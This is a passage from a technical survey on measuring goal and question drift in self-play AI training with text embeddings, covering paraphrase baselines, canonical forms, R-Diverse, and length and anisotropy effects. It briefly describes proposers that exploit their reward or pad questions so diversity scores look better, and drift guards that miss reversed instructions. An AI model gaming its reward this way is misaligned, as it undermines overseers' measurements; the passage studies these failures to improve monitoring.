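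Despite these limits, clustering text performed well compared with the alternatives, and Pillutla and colleagues recommend it as the default. They found that nearest-neighbour and classifier-based estimates also followed human judgements but were slightly worse at identifying good settings for text generation. A Gaussian approximation required an extreme reduction in dimensions, and some transport-based distances did not show the expected trends.

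### Diversity during self-play training

Studies of self-play often measure diversity by counting words instead of using embeddings. Yu and colleagues compared R-Zero's questions over the course of training with those of R-Few, their own version, whose challenger sometimes sees a few human-written examples. R-Zero's score for the variety of adjacent word pairs fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps.

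The score then rose again as R-Zero's questions grew much longer, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the recovery was largely an effect of this length. A 20-word question has 19 adjacent word pairs and a 60-word question has 59, so padding can add new pairs without adding a new subject. R-Few's questions kept a stable length and level of diversity throughout.

Question difficulty did not distinguish the two systems. Yu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write reference answers for questions from different stages of training, then gave all the questions to the same model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Its error rate was higher on questions from later stages for both systems, so tracking difficulty would not have revealed that one generator was padding its questions.

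Drawing the same number of word pairs from each checkpoint before counting the distinct ones can limit the length effect. Plotting length beside every diversity score also helps. Length can affect embeddings too, and both studies by Su and colleagues kept their text samples within a narrow range of lengths. Counting types of question, as Li and colleagues did for R-Zero, avoids the arithmetic effect of length, because a question belongs to one type however long it is.

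The design of a self-play system can make some kinds of coverage easier to measure. In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) train an agent to answer difficult questions with a search engine. Each question starts from a known answer, such as a person's name, drawn from a fixed set. A proposer searches for facts about the answer and writes a question that leads to it. The system checks whether a solver can find the answer when given the proposer's search results mixed with unrelated documents. Only questions that pass this check enter the main contest, where the solver must do its own searching and the proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails.

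Since every question has a known answer, sorting the questions by type of answer requires no embeddings or clusters. The proposer doesn't choose the answers, so any systematic change in their mix would have to come from the checks. Suppose half of the answers are people and half are chemicals, and 80% of the questions about people pass but only 40% of those about chemicals do. People would then make up two thirds of the training questions. Sorting by answer type wouldn't reveal other changes, however. If the proposer came to ask about every person's birthplace, its questions would still cover all the answers.

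Sometimes a narrow set of goals is intended. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov et al., 2026) trains a model to solve one hard programming problem by having it write and solve related problems. One target problem is to find the largest common divisor achievable by groups of numbers that include a given number. The model's related problems include finding the largest integer that divides at least K numbers in a list, and counting how many numbers each divisor divides. This training, without testing any solutions to the target problem, raised the average success rate on a set of difficult problems by 35 percentage points.

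Yoshiyama and colleagues warn that the proposer can drift towards problems that exploit its reward instead of helping with the target. A diversity score alone would not reliably detect this. The score could rise if the proposer moved into unrelated subjects, and it could fall whether the proposer was repeating one trick or concentrating on the right skill. Measuring how many of the target's required concepts the problems cover would be more informative, but someone would have to write a checklist of those concepts for each target.

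The small batches also make diversity hard to measure. Each solver update uses 16 new problems and 32 replayed from earlier steps. An effective number calculated from 16 problems can't exceed 16, so a useful estimate would have to combine new problems from several steps. Measuring the full batch would give more data but show changes later, because if the proposer switched entirely to a new kind of problem, two thirds of the next batch would still be old ones.

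## Paraphrase: the same goal in different words

Most of the measures described so far compare embeddings and count any movement of the vectors as a change in the goals. They can therefore count rewording as drift, as when "chop the apple" becomes "cut the apple into pieces". They can also understate a real change. If an agent switches from "put the knife in the drawer" to "take the knife out of the drawer", the goal reverses but most of the words stay the same, so the vector may hardly move.

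The kitchen example shows how large both errors can be. Suppose the agent rewords all its cutting goals, half of the total, and this moves their vectors by 0.6 units. The 1-Wasserstein distance is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the same as for shift X. Squared MMD with σ = 1 is 2 × 0.5² × (1 − 0.8353) = 0.082, which is more than for shift X. Now suppose the agent instead reverses all its tidying goals, a fifth of the total, and this moves their vectors by only 0.2 units.

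| Change | Goals that really changed | 1-Wasserstein | 2-Wasserstein | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift X | 30% | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.071 |
| Rewording all cutting goals | 0% | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.082 |
| Reversing all tidying goals | 20% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

Squared MMD is higher for the rewording than for shift X because it grows with the square of the share of probability that moves, which is 0.5 for the rewording and 0.3 for shift X. The 2-Wasserstein distance is higher for shift X because it gives long moves more weight. But if the rewording moved the vectors by 0.8 units, its 2-Wasserstein distance would be 0.57, slightly more than for shift X. None of the three measures would detect the reversal, because its values are within the range that chance alone produces with 200 goals per checkpoint.

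Rewording may have no effect on cluster counts, or the counts may exaggerate it, depending on which way the embeddings move. If the reworded cutting goals move away from the other kinds, they stay in the cutting cluster. If they move towards cooking, to (0.6, 0), they are closer to the cooking centre than to the old cutting centre. A live monitor with fixed centres would then show that cutting had disappeared and cooking had risen from 0.3 to 0.8.

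### When two descriptions state the same goal

Calling something a rewording assumes a rule for deciding when two descriptions state the same goal. They could count as the same if they have the same meaning, if they have the same success test, or if they require the same skill. These rules agree on easy pairs and disagree on harder ones:

| Pair of goals | Same meaning? | Same success test? | Same skill? |
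|---|---|---|---|
| "Chop the apple" and "cut the apple into pieces" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Put the knife in the drawer" and "take the knife out of the drawer" | No | No | Mostly |
| "Wash all the dishes" and "leave no dirty dishes" | Not quite | Depends on the kitchen | Depends on the kitchen |
| "Slice the potato" and "slice the apple" | No | No | Yes |
| "Tidy the kitchen", before and after the test starts to require a bare counter | Yes, as far as the words show | No | No |

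The dishes are the hardest case. If washing is the only way to get rid of a dirty dish, both goals are achieved in exactly the same situations. If the agent can also throw dishes away, it can achieve the second goal without washing anything. Whether two descriptions state the same goal can therefore depend on the environment, but the environment is not an input to an embedding of the sentences.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, separate a goal's form from its meaning, as linguists do with sentences. In the account they develop most fully, a goal's meaning is how it ranks the agent's policies, which are its possible ways of choosing actions. Two goals mean the same if they rank all policies in the same order, however they are expressed. One of their examples is a person who wants to eat out less. Cooking at home more is a similar goal in this sense, but it may be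 a better starting point for a plan, since it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. Changing a goal's form can therefore affect how well an agent learns, even when the meaning stays almost the same.

This account is close to the success-test rule, but many tests return a score instead of a yes or no. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change how policies rank, so two tests can give different scores and still express the same goal. But small additions to a score can change the goal. Abel and Ho describe a runner training for a marathon who rewards herself for beating the previous day's time. Unless she also penalises getting slower, the best policy is to alternate between slowing down and speeding up. Comparing only the final success condition would miss this difference.

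The success-test rule best fits the definition of semantic drift as a change in what the goals require. The skill rule is more useful for finding out whether the agent still has something new to learn, since an agent that slices one vegetable after another sets itself different goals but practises only one skill. Of these rules, embeddings of descriptions most closely follow the meaning rule, though imperfectly.

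### How much rewording disturbs embeddings

In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) tested whether embedding models treat paraphrases as equivalent. They had the 27-billion-parameter language model Gemma 3 paraphrase the texts in standard test sets, then scored the embedding models on both versions. They repeated the paraphrasing six times with different random seeds. In the largest group of English tests, nine datasets contain pairs of texts that people have rated for similarity. An embedding model's score is the rank correlation between those ratings and the model's cosine similarities for the pairs, expressed as a percentage.

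Paraphrasing lowered the average score of all five embedding models on these datasets, by 1.7 to 5.1 points, with a mean of 3.9. The largest average drop on one dataset was 10.5 points. On that dataset, the model that scored best on the original texts fell from 81.4 to 67.2. On other tasks, accuracy in sorting bank customers' queries by topic fell by 5.8 points, and a score for clustering newsgroup posts fell by 3.1. Larger models were not more robust; among three sizes of one model family, the smallest model's score dropped least.

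Goal descriptions may be especially vulnerable because they are short. In eight of the nine similarity datasets, the texts average 9 to 23 words, and the average score fell on all eight. The score rose by 0.5 points on the ninth, where the texts average 461 words. Frank and Afli suggest that each word in a short sentence has a disproportionate influence on the sentence's vector, so replacing a few words with synonyms can distort it.

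Some of the drop may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning. Gemma rated its own English paraphrases at 4.26 out of 5 for similarity to the originals, and three other language models gave them average ratings between 4.22 and 4.68. Humans rated only the paraphrases in eight other languages, giving them an average of 4.05, and 13% of the Hausa ratings were zero. The size of the drop also depends on the paraphraser. Gemma changed more words than two alternative models did, and in a first comparison on one dataset its paraphrases caused the largest drop for four of the five embedding models.

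A four-point fall in these scores cannot be converted into a distance between checkpoints, because the scores depend only on the order of the similarities. If rewording moved every vector the same distance in the same direction, the distances between texts would stay the same and the order of their similarities might barely change, but MMD and Wasserstein distance would both show a shift. *PTEB* is good evidence that wording affects embeddings, but the size of the effect on drift has to be measured on the agent's own goals.

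### Small edits that change the goal

The knife and the drawer illustrate the opposite problem, which *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested systematically. The software parses a sentence into a graph that shows who does what to whom, applies one of five fixed rules to the graph, and generates a new sentence from the result. The rules are to negate part of the sentence, swap two elements (such as the biter and the bitten), remove a detail, replace a word with its opposite, or replace a word with a more general one.

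Each test consists of an original sentence, a true paraphrase and an altered sentence. For "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it", the paraphrase is "You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it". The altered version only changes "need" to "don't need". An embedding model passes if it places the original closer to the paraphrase than to the altered sentence. The benchmark includes only altered sentences that a separate model classified, with more than 90% confidence, as contradicting the original. Two people read 200 of the pairs and found that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of them, though the altered sentences were often less fluent.

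In the main set of 11,456 tests, ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases, which share only about 40% of their words with the originals. The best of 29 embedding models passed 82% of these tests, the median model passed 58%, and six models failed more often than they passed. On a second set of 1,737 tests, where the paraphrases share about 90% of their words with the originals, pass rates ranged from 77% to 97%. The models had the most trouble when the paraphrase used different words from the original and the altered sentence used mostly the same ones, a combination that would mislead a drift monitor.

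Antonyms accounted for 31% of the failures, negation for 29%, role swaps for 21%, missing details for 10% and more general words for 9%. These published figures add up to 100%, so they are presumably shares of all failures, not failure rates. Negations made up about 37% of the tests and role swaps about 16%, so a role swap was more likely than a negation to cause a failure. A kitchen agent could produce a role swap by changing "put the plate on the tray" to "put the tray on the plate", which contains the same words.

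When an embedding model fails one of these tests, no distance threshold can fix the error, because any threshold that flags the altered sentence also flags the paraphrase, which is at least as far from the original. Combining many goals into one distance doesn't help either, because that distance is calculated from the same misplaced embeddings.

### The paraphrase baseline

The simplest remedy is to compute the paraphrase baseline, using a language model to write the reworded copy of the reference set. If the baseline is 0.3, a 1-Wasserstein distance of 0.3 between two checkpoints, as in shift X, isn't good evidence that the goals changed.

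With Wasserstein distance, it is better to draw two samples from the starting checkpoint, paraphrase one, and compare it with the other. Comparing a sample with its own paraphrase would make the baseline too low, because each goal is usually close to its paraphrase. Two independent samples have no such matching pairs, so sampling variation inflates the distance between them, as it does in every comparison between checkpoints.

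Subtracting the baseline from the measured distance can also mislead. Suppose the kitchen agent goes through shift X and also rewords its remaining cutting goals. The 1-Wasserstein distance is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.42. The baseline, calculated by rewording all the cutting goals at the starting checkpoint, is 0.3. Subtracting it leaves 0.12, although the real shift is 0.3. The subtraction removes too much because the starting checkpoint has more cutting goals to reword. It is safer to report both numbers and interpret a distance as drift only if it exceeds the baseline.

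A paraphrase baseline depends on the paraphraser, which is the main objection to using one. A language model that changes nearly every word would set a high baseline and hide real drift, while one that changes very little would set the baseline so low that rewording passes as drift. The MMD baseline also depends on whether the changes share a direction. In the example, all the cutting goals move the same way, as they might if the agent adopted a new stock phrase. If each goal instead moved 0.6 units in a random direction in the plane, the 1-Wasserstein distance would still be 0.3, but squared MMD would fall from 0.082 to 0.012. Varied paraphrases can therefore give a much lower MMD baseline than a consistent change of style would.

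Making the paraphrases resemble the change that occurred can reduce this problem. If the later goals are twice as long as the earlier ones, the paraphraser can lengthen the reference goals without adding requirements. Someone should then check a sample, because lengthening a description can easily add a requirement by accident. Even a perfect baseline only prevents rewording from being counted as drift. It doesn't help detect a reversed goal whose vector hardly moved, and a higher threshold makes such a change harder to detect.

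### Averaging over several rewordings

Another approach reduces the influence of wording before the comparison. *GenEOL* (Thirukovalluru and Dhingra, 2024) uses a language model to rewrite a sentence in several ways that keep its meaning, then combines the embeddings of all the versions into one vector. Some versions change the sentence structure, some are more concise, and some share few words with the original. On a standard set of sentence pairs, the combined vectors matched human similarity ratings much better than embeddings of the original sentences alone.

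Averaging the vectors of several paraphrases reduces noise for the same reason that averaging repeated measurements does. If each wording moves a goal's vector by 0.6 units in an unrelated direction, the average of nine wordings will typically be about 0.6/√9 = 0.2 units from the centre. Any bias that all the versions share, such as a phrase the paraphraser often uses, will remain, but it does little harm if it affects both checkpoints equally. For the permutation test, the nine versions should still count as one goal, because they are not independent samples from the generator.

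Averaging can also remove information that matters. *GenEOL* shortens sentences by removing details such as adverbs, on the assumption that they are not essential to the meaning. But an adverb can be part of a goal's success test. "Slice the potato thinly" and "slice the potato" may require different actions, yet the first could be shortened to the second. Averaging doesn't separate opposites either. Rewordings of "put the knife in the drawer" and "take the knife out of the drawer" will mostly mention the same objects and kind of movement, so their averages may be as close together as the original vectors.

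### Comparing canonical forms

One can try to remove the effect of wording, rather than just reduce it, by translating each description into a canonical form. The simplest is a sentence template with slots for an action, an object and a place. A program that tests whether the goal was achieved is more exact. For the knife, the two programs could be in(knife, drawer) and not in(knife, drawer). They look similar, but running both on the final states of the same saved trajectories gives opposite results every time.

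Researchers have built such translators for several kinds of goal. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) uses language models to turn goals such as "make the red ball collide with the green object" into small programs. Each program reads a record of events in a simulated physics puzzle and returns success or failure, plus a partial score between 0 and 1. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) translated by hand 98 games that people had made up and described in words, then checked the programs against what the participants had done. Most of the programs' 249 components had been satisfied by at least one participant. This suggests that the programs describe feasible goals and preserve at least some of the intended meaning, but not that every program matches its description exactly.

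Canonical forms may still depend on the original wording, because the translator works from that wording. The best evidence comes from autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematical writing into a language that a computer can check, such as Lean. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) paraphrased theorems and their proofs in four styles and measured how often models translated both correctly. On one set of problems, the success rate of the model ProofBridge fell from 21.3% on the original wording to 17.6% in two of the styles, while that of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B rose from 1.2% to 12.7% in one of them. ProofBridge scored 4.1 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original texts but lower in all four paraphrased styles. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) also found that close paraphrases affected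 both whether a translation had the right meaning and whether it was valid code.

These error rates would probably not carry over to kitchen goals, which are much easier to translate than full proofs, but the dependence on wording might. If an agent's later goals use a style that the translator handles better, the collection of programs will change even though the goals have not. Translating several paraphrases of each goal and counting how often the programs differ would test for this. Recording how many translations fail at each checkpoint would also help, because dropping the failures could remove one kind of goal more than another.

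Even correctly translated goals can be hard to compare, because two programs can look different and express the same condition. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) notes that work on formal mathematics needs special measures of equivalence for this reason. One such measure searches for a proof of each statement from the other. For an agent's goals, it is easier to run the programs on a shared set of trajectories, but the set has to include successes. If all the trajectories come from an agent that has never cooked anything, the tests for "fry the parsley" and "roast the potato" will fail every time, and the two goals will appear to be the same.

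### R-Diverse and hidden repetition

*R-Diverse* applies a canonical form to the questions that a self-play system writes for itself. It starts from a fault in how R-Zero penalizes its challenger for repeating itself. R-Zero measures repetition with BLEU, a score for how many words and short phrases two texts share. R-Zero groups similar questions within a batch and deducts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every question in that group. In a batch of 100, a question in a group of 20 would receive a penalty of 0.2.

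This penalty fell steadily over training, which would suggest more varied questions, but two other measures of repetition rose. One compared new questions with those from earlier rounds, and the other compared questions within a round. *R-Diverse* calls the mismatch a diversity illusion and gives two causes. The penalty covers only the current batch, so the challenger can reuse old questions without losing reward. It also compares only words, so the challenger can repeat the same task in a new form.

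The examples in *R-Diverse* show different kinds of similarity. Three questions ask, in slightly different words, how many ways the letters of "MATHEMATICS" can be arranged with no two vowels adjacent, so they have the same meaning and the same answer. Another group asks for the smallest n such that n, n + 1 and n + 2 are divisible by three given numbers, and only the numbers change. The answers differ, so the success tests differ too, but the same method solves them all. Both groups are repetitive under the skill rule, but only the first is repetitive under the success-test rule.

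R-Diverse adopts the skill rule. A code-writing model translates each question into a Python function that would solve it. The model is instructed to use variables such as x and y instead of meaningful names and to separate the numbers from the procedure. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits should then produce nearly the same function as one about the wheels of cars and motorcycles. A second model embeds each function, and the cosine similarity between two embeddings measures how similar the questions are.

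The system applies this measure within each batch and also to a memory of suitable questions from all earlier rounds. The memory penalty is

0.5 × max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, mean similarity − 0.25).

If a new question has a similarity of 0.9 to its closest predecessor and 0.35 to the memory as a whole, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. The first term discourages copying a particular question, and the second discourages returning to well-covered areas. Questions from the memory also make up 30% of the solver's training data, so that it doesn't forget earlier skills.

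With a base model of 4 billion parameters, R-Diverse raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 52.6 over five rounds. R-Zero reached 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth. Removing the memory penalty and the replayed questions reduced R-Diverse's final score by 3.0 points, and removing the translation into code reduced it by 1.8. Keeping a memory of old questions therefore seems to have helped more than translating questions into code to detect old ones in a new form.

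### What the code leaves out

*R-Diverse* acknowledges that its measure may not work for tasks that are hard to express as code. Someone must decide what counts as tidy before "Tidy the kitchen" can become a program, and that decision could change the goal. Even when a task can be written as code, the code can hide some changes. The prompt instructs the code-writing model to infer what an ambiguous or faulty question was meant to ask, rather than report the problem. In one example given to the model, a question about velocity includes an irrelevant voltage, and the correct output ignores it and divides distance by time. Repairing questions this way makes sense for measuring skills, but it would conceal the fall in the share of valid questions that Li, Huang and colleagues found in R-Zero.

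Removing names causes a similar problem. R-Diverse's method would probably give "slice the potato" and "slice the apple" almost the same code, so an agent that switched completely from potatoes to apples would show little drift. Anyone applying the success-test rule should keep the object names. Embedding the program may also bring back the problem of small edits, because a single "not" can reverse a test while barely changing its code. The *Sentence Smith* results are for sentence embeddings, so they don't show how often this happens with code. Running the programs instead of embedding them avoids this problem.

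### Evaluating with the measure used in training

R-Diverse's challenger earns more reward when its questions have dissimilar code embeddings. Three of the measurements that *R-Diverse* uses to show greater diversity come from the same embeddings: repetition across rounds, repetition within a round, and average distance from the centre. These would improve if the questions became more varied, or if the challenger found questions whose code merely looked different. R-Zero never trained on these embeddings, so this problem doesn't affect the measured rise in its repetition.

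As a further check, GPT-4o judged whether each new question duplicated an earlier one. Over training, the share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% for R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% for R-Diverse. This check still depends partly on the embedding model, because GPT-4o saw only the three earlier questions with the most similar embeddings. If R-Diverse reworded a repeated question so much that its embedding no longer resembled the original's, GPT-4o might never have seen the original. GPT-4o was also instructed to count any two problems with the same core method as duplicates, and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. Even if it made no errors, the percentages therefore reflect repeated skills more than repeated questions.

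A growing memory can also raise the share of new questions that match an earlier one. Suppose a generator always chooses at random from 1,000 equally likely types of question. With 1,000 past questions in memory, a new question has a 63% chance of matching the type of at least one of them. With 2,000, the chance is 86%, although the generator hasn't changed. This could explain some of R-Zero's rise from 71% to 84%. R-Diverse's share fell even though its memory was growing too, so the contrast between the systems is more informative than the size of either change. Comparing each round with a random sample of earlier questions, using the same sample size every time, would remove this effect.

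Other measurements support the conclusion that R-Zero's questions became repetitive. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, trained R-Zero again and embedded its questions without translating them into code. The questions were then sorted into 128 groups, which came from clustering about 12,500 existing competition problems. The untrained base model's questions fell into 89 groups and R-Zero's into 65. The effective number of groups, calculated from the published entropies, fell from about 31 to 13. One group contained 951 of R-Zero's questions, almost all about when one polynomial is divisible by another. Embeddings of ordinary text can therefore detect this much repetition, even though R-Zero's own penalty did not prevent it.

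Mishra's own system, Prism, has the same circularity as R-Diverse. It rewards questions from rarely visited groups, and the same embedding model and groups are then used to measure its coverage, which is 107 of the 128 groups. Mishra recognises this and recommends checking with other embedding models or embedding-free measures. Accuracy on outside benchmarks is one independent check. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, adding the diversity reward to R-Zero raised accuracy from 79.60% to 80.46%, a much smaller change than the one in coverage. If an agent is rewarded for novelty, at least one drift measure should stay out of the reward, and a judge looking for repeated goals should receive candidates found by a different method from the one used in training.

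## How the choice of embedding model affects measured drift

Movement in the vectors of an agent's goals shows that the goals have changed only if the embedding model separates goals that differ in ways the designer cares about and keeps together goals that differ only in other ways. This assumption can fail when paraphrasing a goal moves its vector, or when reversing the goal's meaning barely moves it.

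Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, examine this premise in studies that use embedding distances to measure qualities such as novelty or bias. Suppose a vector e divides neatly into a part c, which holds the quality of interest, and a part z, which holds everything else. The squared distance between two texts is then

‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖² = ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖² + ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖².

A total distance of 0.5 can mean that two goals are 0.4 apart in what they require and 0.3 apart in style, or the reverse. Real embeddings are harder to interpret because these two parts aren't labelled. None of the 17 papers that Li and colleagues reviewed fully showed that its score measured more than topic, style or length. In their own demonstration, which scored short comments for gratitude, topic alone accounted for 78% of the variation in the score. Adding the score to topic, style and length still improved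 predictions of human labels, so a measure affected by these factors can contain some information about what it is meant to measure.

### Topic against action, polarity and quantity

Under the skill rule, "slice the potato" belongs with "slice the apple", but an embedding model may group it with "wash the potato" because both are about a potato. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points to the scale that researchers commonly use to define similarity, where 0 means that two texts are on different topics and 0.2 means that they are on the same topic but not equivalent. Models that score well on this scale have learned to treat topic as the main component of similarity.

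*Instruction Embedding* (2024) argues that instructions should be grouped by task, and builds a specialised embedding model that uses verb–noun pairs to define the tasks. For one pair of instructions, ordinary embeddings give a similarity of 0.32 and the specialised ones give 0.83. A simpler option for short goals is to extract the verb and the object and measure drift in each separately.

Reversing a goal often changes only one word. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a drift guard from a working agent system. The guard raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between a rewritten instruction and the original falls below 0.60. It raised no alarms for 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, because every similarity was above 0.83. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96.

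A different threshold would not have helped much. Even when Frias tuned the threshold on the test data, the guard's average accuracy on changed and faithful rewrites was at most 58%, where guessing gives 50%. The guard handled weakened instructions worse than negated ones. In one of the two test sets, every instruction weakened from "must" to "should" scored as more similar to its original than any faithful rewrite did. The test sets were small and came from a single project, but their short imperative sentences resemble goal descriptions.

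A vector may contain information about polarity that has little effect on distance. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied models that match images with captions. Adding "not" to a concept moved its text vector by 31% of the vector's length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts, but the similarity scores reflected this shift poorly. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested models that match sounds with text. In one model, changing the polarity moved the vectors only 0.12 times as far as changing the concept did. If text-only models behave similarly, a small classifier trained on labelled goals could detect reversals that MMD or Wasserstein distance would miss.

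Quantities cause similar trouble. "Cut the apple into two pieces" and "cut the apple into eight pieces" have different success tests but almost the same words. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. With single-digit numbers, which are the most likely in kitchen goals, the best model reached 62.5%. This task requires comparing a number with a limit, which is harder than detecting that two numbers differ, so a model could fail it and still give the two apple goals noticeably different vectors.

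### Length and style

An agent may first write "slice the potato" and later write "use the knife to slice the potato on the counter". If the potato is always on the counter and the knife is the only tool, the two goals are the same, but an embedding model will usually give them different vectors.

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, show how much text length alone can change cosine similarity. They re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservative users' comments on a Reddit forum had become more alike after late 2022, which was based on a rise of 0.0081 in the average cosine similarity between comments, relative to its earlier trend. They took 20,000 long comments and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. Between 10 and 150 words, the average similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968 under DeBERTa, the model used in the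 original analysis, which is about eight times the reported change. Under BGE, which was built for comparing sentences, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. Under mpnet, another sentence model, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

These are similarities within one set of texts, but they also imply a minimum distance between sets. In a large set of unit vectors, the average similarity is almost exactly the squared length of the average vector. Under BGE, that length therefore grew from √0.452 = 0.67 to √0.612 = 0.78, so the two average vectors are at least 0.11 apart. The 1-Wasserstein distance can't be smaller than the distance between the averages, so a drift monitor that uses it would report at least 0.11 between short and long versions of the same comments. Shortening a comment also removes some of its content, so length may not account for the whole distance.

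Liu and Shu then tested the effect of length alone by replacing each comment with a random one of about the same length, from any month and either political side, and repeating the analysis. This placebo reproduced 81% of the reported difference between conservative and liberal users. Conservative users' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking, and this change in length showed up in the original analysis as a change in content.

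One could run the same placebo on goals without computing new embeddings, by replacing each goal with a random goal of the same length from anywhere in the run and recalculating the distance between checkpoints. The test fails if length and time are too closely linked. If every early goal has four words and every late goal has twelve, the replacements for late goals will also be late goals, and the placebo will reproduce real drift along with the length effect. A paraphrase baseline with lengthened early goals would then be a better test.

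Evidence for a strong length effect is mixed. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) examined 4,410 texts, found no single embedding dimension that correlated strongly with length, and concluded that length alone was unlikely to change cosine similarity much. However, many weak correlations can add up, and the effect also varies by model. In Liu and Shu's results on answers from the question site Stack Exchange, similarity rose with length under DeBERTa, fell with length up to about 40 words under mpnet, and hardly changed under BGE. The effect therefore has to be measured for the model and texts in question.

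The effect of length on a text's embedding also depends on what the added words contain. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) lengthened texts by repeating the same content, adding the sentences that came next, or adding random sentences. The embeddings of longer texts crowded together most when the content was most mixed. Padding a goal with filler may therefore move its embedding less than adding several subgoals, which really changes the goal.

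Very short texts may give unstable or biased embeddings. For this reason, Jo and Raghavan (2026) left out story drafts of under 200 words and pitch drafts of under 75 in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, which tracked how people's stories and product pitches changed as they wrote. They did not measure the effect of length, but most goal descriptions are far shorter than both limits.

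### Vectors in a narrow cone

Some embedding models place all texts in roughly the same direction from the origin, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. In Liu and Shu's data, random pairs of comments had an average similarity of 0.924 under DeBERTa and 0.111 under mpnet. The goals "slice the potato" and "open the fridge" might therefore score 0.92 under DeBERTa, a score that under mpnet would suggest the two texts were nearly identical.

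*Closed Forms and Synthetic Twins* (2026) gives a formula for an idealised cone, in which every vector has length 1 and the same component along one shared direction. If m is the average cosine similarity of random pairs, the angle θ between two vectors satisfies

sin(θ/2) = √(1 − m) · sin(φ/2),

where φ is the angle between them after the shared direction is removed. The straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 sin(θ/2), so the cone multiplies every distance by √(1 − m). The table applies this to a change in goals that would have a 1-Wasserstein distance of 0.30 without a cone.

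| Embedding model | Average similarity of random pairs | Distances multiplied by | Measured drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.924 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| BGE | 0.520 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| mpnet | 0.111 | 0.94 | 0.28 |

An alarm set at 0.2 would go off under BGE and mpnet but not under DeBERTa. MMD has the same problem if its bandwidth is carried over from another embedding model, but not if the bandwidth is set by the median heuristic, because it then shrinks by the same factor as the distances.

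In the idealised cone, the order of the distances never changes. In real models it can, because a few directions may also contain most of the variation between texts. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 19 embedding models with 19 similarity measures. For the nine models with such concentrated variation, comparing the rank order of the vectors' entries correlated better with human labels than cosine did, by 0.053 on average. For the other ten, no alternative was noticeably better than cosine.

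Parupudi tests for this problem by measuring the share of total variance that lies in the single most variable dimension. A share above 1% is a warning sign. This share is easy to calculate for an agent's own goals, and checking it is safer than relying on how the model was trained. E5-Mistral has concentrated variance despite being trained for cosine similarity, while multilingual BERT has well-spread variance without that training.

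A common remedy for the cone is centring, which subtracts the average vector from every text's vector. If all checkpoints use the same average, centring alone leaves every distance unchanged, so it has no effect on Wasserstein distance or Gaussian MMD. Many analyses then rescale the centred vectors to length 1, which can distort the results. Liu and Shu tried this on stories from an experiment in which writers given an AI-generated idea produced more similar stories than unaided writers. After centring and rescaling, the AI-assisted stories appeared less similar under all three embedding models. They had been closer to the overall average, so their centred vectors were short, and rescaling magnified small differences between them. Rescaling could also magnify small differences between an agent's most typical goals.

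### Goals unlike the model's training text

Agents may also write goals in a style that the embedding model has rarely seen. For example, an agent might shorten "Put two slices of potato in the oven" to "potato/slice x2 > oven". The vectors could then move because the notation is unfamiliar, or cluster together because the embedding model can't tell one piece of shorthand from another. Sullivan and Koller's work on language drift, described earlier, concerns a similar change in models' written reasoning.

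Embedding models are known to be sensitive to notation, though no published study seems to have measured this for an agent's own shorthand. Deng and colleagues found that accuracy varied by up to 12 percentage points with the format of the numbers. It was highest for numbers such as 0.8 and no better than guessing for four-digit integers. A specialised model may not help. Fin-E5, a model for financial text, scored 51.7% on their original set of financial questions, about the same as the average of 51.9%. One check is to have someone rewrite a sample of shorthand goals as ordinary sentences. If the rewritten goals show much less drift, the notation probably caused the difference.

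### Keeping the embedding model frozen

Embedding goals with the agent's own network, which already reads every goal, can make an unchanged goal appear to move, because training changes the network. Suppose training shifts the vectors of all the kitchen goals by 0.5 units along the line from cutting to cooking, while the agent writes the same goals as before. The 1-Wasserstein distance is then 0.5 and squared MMD with σ = 1 is 0.092, both larger than for shift X, in which 30% of the goals really changed.

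A changing network can hide drift too. If it learns to place cutting and cooking at the same point, shift X will have a distance of zero when measured with the later network. Vectors from the agent's network are useful for studying how the agent represents its goals, but that is a different question from which goals it writes.

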